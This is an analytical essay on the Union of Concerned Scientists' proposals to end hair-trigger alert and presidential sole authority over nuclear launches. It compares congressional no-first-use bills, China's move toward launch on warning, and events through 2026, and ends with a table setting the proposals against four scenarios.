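The UCS case is weaker on command and communications than on submarines. UCS relies on a 2015 State Department statement that the command system would survive a surprise attack. Blair thought the system was acutely vulnerable and saw that as one reason the military relies so heavily on reacting fast. Correll called it "assured, reliable, resilient," while Kadlec listed new satellites and airborne command posts that the Pentagon is buying to keep it survivable. Blair still wanted to end launch on warning and scrap the silo missiles, but he would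 have made protecting the command system the top priority of the modernization plan.

The main official objection to taking missiles off alert has been that, in a crisis, an adversary might attack before the United States had finished putting them back on alert. Barack Obama had promised as a candidate to work with Russia on ending hair-trigger alert, but his administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy cited this risk and kept the missiles ready. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had already rejected taking missiles off alert in 1998.

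UCS answers that if the United States had no plans to launch on warning, it would have no reason to put the missiles back on alert, so there would be no race. This is sound as long as a president sticks to the plan under pressure, but UCS's preferred method makes that harder to count on because it can be reversed quickly. Each silo has a safety switch that maintenance crews use to prevent a launch, and in 1991 crews needed no more than two days to switch off 450 older missiles this way. Switching them back on is about as quick. UCS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Hair-Trigger Alert* (2015) gives a few hours for a single silo and up to a few days for the whole force. A nervous president could therefore start a race, and an enemy would know it. Storing the warheads separately would be slower to reverse and easier for Russia to check.

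To avoid this problem, Brown and Lewis suggest that the president leave some forces on alert but order the military to plan and exercise for retaliation after days instead of minutes. Since those forces would already be on alert, there could be no race to re-alert them, although the missiles would still be ready if a president changed course. Andreasen, in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*, would negotiate with Russia first and aim to take all nuclear weapons off prompt launch worldwide within a decade. UCS would prefer a joint step but does not want the United States to wait for one.

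UCS gives reasons besides false warnings for taking missiles off alert. In October 2010, a launch center in Wyoming lost contact with its 50 missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. Blair pointed out that the center couldn't have detected or canceled an unauthorized launch during that time. UCS also worries about hackers, who could not launch a missile that was off alert.

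### China after 2016

The UCS argument included China from the start. In 2016 China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, but UCS had found Chinese military writers calling for an early warning system and missiles on alert. Wright (2016), in *The Case for Ending Hair-Trigger Alert*, observed that the United States could hardly object while it kept so much of its own arsenal ready to fire. UCS hoped that a change in US policy might sway the debate in China.

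The United States made no such change, and China has moved considerably closer to the posture UCS feared. Andrew Erickson (2025), summarizing the Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military, writes that China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds and get an alert to a command center in three to four minutes. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles "very likely intended" for what it calls early warning counterstrike (Breaking Defense, *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable*, 2025). In December 2024 the Chinese military fired several ICBMs in quick succession, which the Pentagon interpreted as practice for such a strike (The Washington Times, 2025). Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee (2026) in April described a "policy shift" toward launch on warning.

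Kristensen and Korda are more cautious, describing the warning system as still under development. They think China keeps the vast majority of its warheads in storage. Perhaps up to 34 were with operational forces in January 2026, and some may occasionally be on high alert.

UCS was right about the direction China was taking. American restraint probably would not have changed it, because UCS itself says the Chinese military was also worried about American missile defenses and accurate conventional weapons, and taking ICBMs off alert would not have removed either. But false alarms matter more now, because China's warning system is new and UCS notes that false alarms are more common in a system's early years.

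### Can three people decide in ten minutes?

UCS has made two different arguments about how short warning time relates to sole authority. In 2017, Wright argued that one person makes the launch decision because time is short, so ending launch on warning would remove the reason for sole authority. In 2018, Gronlund and colleagues argued that three people could take part even in a launch on warning, with less than ten minutes to decide, because the command center can quickly reach people on the succession list.

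The 2017 argument is easier to defend, though it addresses only one of the two reasons in the Senate committee's document. Civilian control would still be a reason to keep the decision away from generals, but it is a weak reason to keep it away from a vice president. If the 2018 claim is true, short warning time never required a single decider.

Gronlund and colleagues cite no exercise to support this claim, and the closest public evidence suggests otherwise. Blair wrote that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, many involving North Korean missiles, notification often failed to reach the president's key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, leaving the president with only the head of Strategic Command. Secure communications are also much less reliable when the president is traveling.

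Blair's account doesn't test the UCS plan. He gave no failure rate, and the officers running those calls didn't have to wait for anyone, as they would if two votes were required. The people missing were advisers, whereas the plan would use the system that tracks presidential successors. Even if that system locates the Speaker, the Speaker must still be connected on a secure line, identified and briefed within a few minutes. Once all three people are on the call, a yes-or-no vote might take seconds. The plan looks feasible with 12 minutes and would be tight with six. With Lewis's two or three minutes, the decision would probably fall back to the president alone. To find out, the military would need to run unannounced exercises at night with the actual officials.

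Short warning time is no argument against a veto over a first strike that a reckless president orders when no attack appears to be under way. Such a president faces no deadline, so the command center could take an hour to find the Speaker, and either official could stop the order.

A false warning is different because it would reach all three deciders through the same sensors, officers and hurried briefing. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said that planners had built a process that "powerfully biased" the president toward launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair called this "jamming" the president, and the other two deciders would face the same pressure. One of them might doubt the warning, as the Soviet officer did in 1983, and under the UCS plan any one of the three could stop a launch. But that officer worked with warning systems professionally, while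 a Speaker of the House would be relying on a general's description of an attack, with only minutes to decide.

Waiting for a nuclear explosion before retaliating prevents a launch in response to a false warning, whether one person decides or three. But it does not stop a president who wants to strike first, since a first strike requires no warning.

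## UCS advocacy in Congress and in public, 2016 to 2026

Most of the bills in Congress on launch authority address the first use of nuclear weapons. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid first use unless Congress authorized it, and one from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith would forbid it altogether. Neither bill would require two officials to concur in a launch. UCS has urged Congress to pass the Warren and Smith bill. When Donald Trump threatened Iran in April 2026, UCS called for a ban on first use but did not mention its own plan.

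### The Markey and Lieu bill

Markey and Lieu first introduced their bill in 2016, when Barack Obama was president, and have reintroduced it several times. Under the 2017 version, which Mulligan quotes, the president could not use the armed forces for a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. A strike counted as first use unless the president had determined that the enemy had "first launched a nuclear strike" against the United States or an ally. A president who believed a false warning could therefore have launched without asking Congress. Lieu's 2019 House bill kept the same definition of first use.

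Markey's current bill, S. 192, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would cut off federal money for a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had first confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or certain allies, so the president could not make that judgment alone.

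The bill would probably prohibit a launch on warning, because a missile still in the air is hard to describe as a strike that has already happened. Markey and Lieu seem to read it the same way. In a letter to Joe Biden that Senator Markey's office (2024) published, they wrote that without approval from Congress a president could order a launch only if the country "had already been attacked with a nuclear weapon." But the bill does not mention launch on warning, and government lawyers could argue that a strike begins when the missiles leave their silos. Adding a sentence that defines a strike as a nuclear explosion would settle the question.

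The new definition has two other weaknesses. It requires only that someone has carried out a nuclear strike, whereas the old one concerned what "the enemy" had done. Read literally, it would let the president use nuclear weapons against one country after a nuclear strike by another. The bill also has no fallback if the attack kills the defense secretary or the chairman, so retaliation would technically count as first use until a successor took over.

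No version has come close to passing. The 2017 bill died in committee at the end of 2018, according to the tracking service BillTrack50, and the 2023 Senate bill did not advance after it was referred to committee. S. 192 had six cosponsors and went to the Foreign Relations Committee on the day Markey introduced it. As of June 2026, Congress Docket, another tracking site, listed no further action. Lieu's companion bill, H.R. 669, was in the House Foreign Affairs Committee in August 2026 with no vote scheduled, according to Modern Action, a site that helps people write to Congress. Markey also drafted the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill for 2026. S. 192 and H.R. 669 will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

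It is unclear whether UCS ever formally endorsed the Markey and Lieu bill. In March 2017 it published a fact sheet explaining the bill and the danger it addressed. When Markey and Lieu reintroduced the bill in 2023, Senator Markey's office (2023) listed seven endorsing groups, including Global Zero and Physicians for Social Responsibility, but not UCS. This omission doesn't mean UCS opposed the bill. UCS may have withheld its endorsement because the bill would let Congress authorize first use, which UCS wants to rule out.

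### The Warren and Smith bill

UCS clearly supported the other bill. When Smith introduced an early version in November 2017, Lisbeth Gronlund strongly supported it in *Congress Should Pass Bill Establishing Policy that US Will Not Use Nuclear Weapons First* (2017). Warren and Smith introduced identical bills in January 2019, and Stephen Young, UCS's Washington representative on nuclear issues, wrote in *'No-First-Use' Bills Introduced Today Would Strengthen US Security* (2019) that "Congress should pass this legislation." When they reintroduced the legislation in April 2021, Young encouraged every member of Congress to cosponsor it.

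The bill states its policy in one sentence, which the Congressional Research Service (2019) quotes: "It is the policy of the United States to not use nuclear weapons first." It doesn't cut off funding, set up a procedure or name a penalty. An officer could cite it as a reason to question an order, but a declaration of policy is a weaker reason than the prohibition in S. 192.

In 2021 Young gave two reasons for the bill. The first was that adversaries would feel less pressure to strike early in a crisis if they were confident that the United States would not strike first. This is plausible if they believe the promise. The second was that no president would be able to start a nuclear war because of a false warning, which overstates what the bill would do. A president who believes a warning thinks the other side has already started the war, so a promise not to go first would not prevent the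 launch. To prevent it, the United States would also have to end launch on warning, which UCS wants but the bill leaves out.

UCS staff have also differed on how much the bill would change. In 2017 Gronlund said that under existing policy the United States would consider using nuclear weapons first against Russia, China or North Korea. In 2019 Young said, "with some confidence," that the military had no plans to do so. Both could be right, since a government can reserve the option of first use without planning for it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has promised not to use nuclear weapons against most countries that lack them, but it has not ruled out first use in general or specified when it might use them first.

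Congress has been divided over the no-first-use bill. Senator Dianne Feinstein argued that the only moral use for US nuclear weapons was to deter others from using theirs, and Common Dreams (2021) listed her among the bill's supporters. Senator Deb Fischer said the proposal "betrays a naïve and disturbed world view." Warren and Smith said in 2019 that it would put into law "what most Americans already believe," according to a release from the House Armed Services Committee Democrats. Even if that is true, it is little evidence of public support for ending sole authority, because a voter could oppose first use and still want the president alone to control retaliation.

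Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 bill became law. *Key National Security Legislation 2025-2026*, a list by the arms control group Council for a Livable World, includes the Markey and Lieu bill but no Warren and Smith bill. Warren and Smith don't appear to have reintroduced theirs in this Congress, though the list isn't complete.

### Proposals closer to concurrence

In February 2021, House Democrats led by Jimmy Panetta and Lieu wrote to Biden asking him to give up sole authority. One option they listed was to require the vice president and the Speaker to agree to a launch. This closely matches the plan UCS had published three years earlier, but the similarity doesn't show that UCS influenced the letter.

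The Speaker's veto came up again in 2024, when Representative Scott Peters submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36* would have barred spending on a first-use strike unless the president decided that it was in the country's best interests and the Speaker "validates the decision." The president could still have ordered retaliation without the Speaker's approval. This would have avoided the risk of an official blocking a response to an attack, but it would have made the constitutional problem worse, because the only person checking the president would have been a member of Congress.

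*The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, a House bill from May of that year, is closer to cabinet certification. It would require the defense secretary to certify to congressional leaders that a first-use strike was valid and legal. The bill makes exceptions for a nuclear attack, a declared war and launch on warning, according to *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War* (2026), a release from Representative Gabe Vasquez's office. Congressional leaders would receive the certification but could not vote on the strike, although Vasquez said Congress "should have a say."

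Two resolutions come closer to UCS's full program by calling on the United States to end sole authority, renounce first use and take its nuclear weapons off high alert. *Our Congressional Resolutions* (2025), from the grassroots disarmament campaign Back from the Brink, counts 64 cosponsors in the House and nine in the Senate. That is much more support than S. 192 had in the Senate at its introduction, but members find it easier to sign a nonbinding resolution. Neither resolution specifies who would have to agree to a launch.

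### From the Capitol attack to the threats against Iran

UCS made its clearest public appeal for concurrence on January 7, 2021, the day after a mob attacked the Capitol. In *Science Group Urges Biden Administration to Limit Presidential Authority* (2021), UCS scientist Laura Grego urged Biden to put the plan into effect as soon as possible after taking office and to adopt a no-first-use policy.

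That December, as the Biden administration prepared its review of nuclear policy, UCS delivered a letter to Biden from nearly 700 scientists and engineers, including 21 Nobel laureates. According to the UCS release that Common Dreams published as *Nobel Laureates Call on Biden to Reduce Risk of Nuclear War* (2021), the signers wanted no first use, fewer deployed weapons and no replacement for the current ICBMs. They also wanted presidents to need the approval of "one or more additional government officials." This was looser than UCS's earlier request because it no longer ruled out officials whom the president could fire. Either Cabinet certification or concurrence would satisfy it. The looser wording may have made the letter easier to sign.

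UCS had some reason to hope Biden would act on first use. In January 2017, as vice president, he had said it was hard to imagine a plausible scenario in which the United States would need to use nuclear weapons first. But his administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review considered a no-first-use policy and rejected it as too risky, given the non-nuclear weapons that rivals were developing. The administration also kept sole authority. In December 2024, Markey and Lieu were still asking Biden to require congressional authorization for first use before he left office.

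UCS returned to the subject in October 2025, when Netflix was about to release *A House of Dynamite*, Kathryn Bigelow's film about a single missile heading for the United States. In *Five Things to Know Before Watching A House of Dynamite* (2025), UCS analyst Jennifer Knox explained sole authority to the film's audience. Although the film was an unusually good opportunity to promote concurrence, Knox instead ended by asking Congress to stop expanding the nuclear weapons complex, including the production of new plutonium cores for warheads.

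The United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026. UCS's first response, *Trump's War Against Iran Raises Nuclear Risks* (2026), appeared on March 2 and dealt mainly with the danger that other countries would build nuclear weapons to protect themselves. In it, UCS called on Congress to rein in the president but made no request about launch authority.

On April 7, 2026, Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran gave in to his demands. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) interpreted his remarks and Vice President JD Vance's as threats to use nuclear weapons. It asked Congress to pass a law that day against using nuclear weapons first "in any circumstance" and urged its members to contact their representatives. UCS noted that members of Congress had proposed versions of such a law before, but it did not name a bill or mention concurrence.

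UCS did not say why it left concurrence out, but there was a good reason to. Vance was next in line to the presidency, so under the UCS plan he would have been one of the two people whose agreement Trump needed, and UCS was accusing him of hinting at a nuclear strike. Trump was also unlikely to limit his own power, so UCS had to turn to Congress. UCS has not dropped its objection to sole authority, which its website still called "dangerous and outdated" in November 2026.

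Trump said on April 23, 2026, that he would not use a nuclear weapon against Iran (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*). But in May, Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that he had many of the psychological traits that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

In September Trump threatened at the United Nations to "annihilate" Iran, and Common Dreams' *'This Would Be a Nuclear Genocide'* (2026) reported condemnation from around the world. UCS took this as an implied nuclear threat and warned in *Trump's Threats at UN Increase Nuclear Proliferation Risks* that such threats made other countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons for protection, a concern it had also raised in March. In early November the commentator Tucker Carlson warned that Trump might be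 considering a nuclear strike on Iran. Common Dreams' *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack* (2026) reported that people from across the political spectrum called on Trump to rule it out.

### Can Congress forbid first use?

Markey and Lieu rely on Congress's power to declare war. S. 192 asserts that a first-use strike would be a major act of war and would violate the Constitution without a declaration of war by Congress. This argument is strong when the target is a country at peace with the United States, because the president would be starting a war.

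The argument is weaker once a war is under way. The bill quotes the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which lets a president send forces into combat without a declaration of war if Congress has specifically authorized it or after an attack on the United States or its forces. In either case the country may already be lawfully at war, and using a nuclear weapon looks more like a battlefield decision for the commander in chief. S. 192 would still require a declaration, which Congress has not issued since 1942. In their letter to Biden, Markey and Lieu asked only for "express authorization from Congress," which would be easier to defend.

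The ban on spending gives Congress a second argument, because Congress controls federal money. The ban's main effect would be to give officers at the command center and Strategic Command a clear legal reason to refuse a launch order. It would not physically prevent a launch, because the government has already built the missiles and trained the crews. A president could reply that Congress can't use its control of money to take over a commander's decisions.

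Rebecca Hersman, who directed a nuclear policy project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued against the 2017 bill on practical grounds. IssueVoter quotes her as saying that the president must be able to react "responsibly and quickly". An unprovoked strike does not require speed, but her objection has some merit against S. 192, which would probably make the president wait for a nuclear explosion before launching.

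UCS has not been entirely consistent about what Congress can do. In 2019 it said that "only the administration" could require two other people to concur in a launch order, but that same year it asked Congress to pass the Warren and Smith bill, which would ban first use. UCS might answer that first use is a question of policy, while concurrence changes how the president commands the forces. But a ban on all first use would take more power from the president than a concurrence requirement. If Congress can impose the ban, it can probably also require a second approval for first use, though it may not be able to give that role to the Speaker of the House.

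The Iran war also showed how hard it is for Congress to enforce a limit. In June 2026 both chambers voted to direct the president to end the hostilities, which *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) called a first since 1973. Trump refused to comply. According to Rep. Larson's office, he claimed that his renewed attacks were a new conflict that restarted the 60-day clock. *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, 2026) called for firmer action by Congress.

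A president could defy a ban on first use in the same way, but officers would have to decide within minutes whether to carry out a single order that a statute plainly forbade. That might make the ban more effective than a vote to end a war already under way. Enacting the ban would be harder, because the president would have to sign it or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto.

### Four cases

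The table compares the proposals in four situations. In the false warning, sensors report missiles that don't exist. In the confirmed attack, nuclear weapons have already exploded on American territory. "Certification" refers to the Betts and Waxman version.

| Case | Concurrence | Certification | Markey and Lieu (S. 192) | Warren and Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovoked strike | Either official can stop it | Either cabinet member can refuse, but the president can fire them | Illegal unless Congress has declared war and authorized the strike | Against declared policy, but with no means of enforcement |
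| First use in a conventional war | Either official can stop it | Same as above, but officials may dispute whether the exception for enemy attack applies | Illegal unless Congress has declared war and authorized the strike | Against declared policy, but with no means of enforcement |
| False warning | Either official can stop it, but both see the same false data, and the president decides alone if neither is reachable | Probably no check, because the country appears to be under attack | Probably illegal, because no strike has happened yet | Little or no check, because the president believes the enemy has gone first |
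| Confirmed attack | Both must agree if the command center can reach them, so one refusal blocks retaliation | President decides alone | President decides alone once the defense secretary and the chairman confirm the strike | President decides alone |
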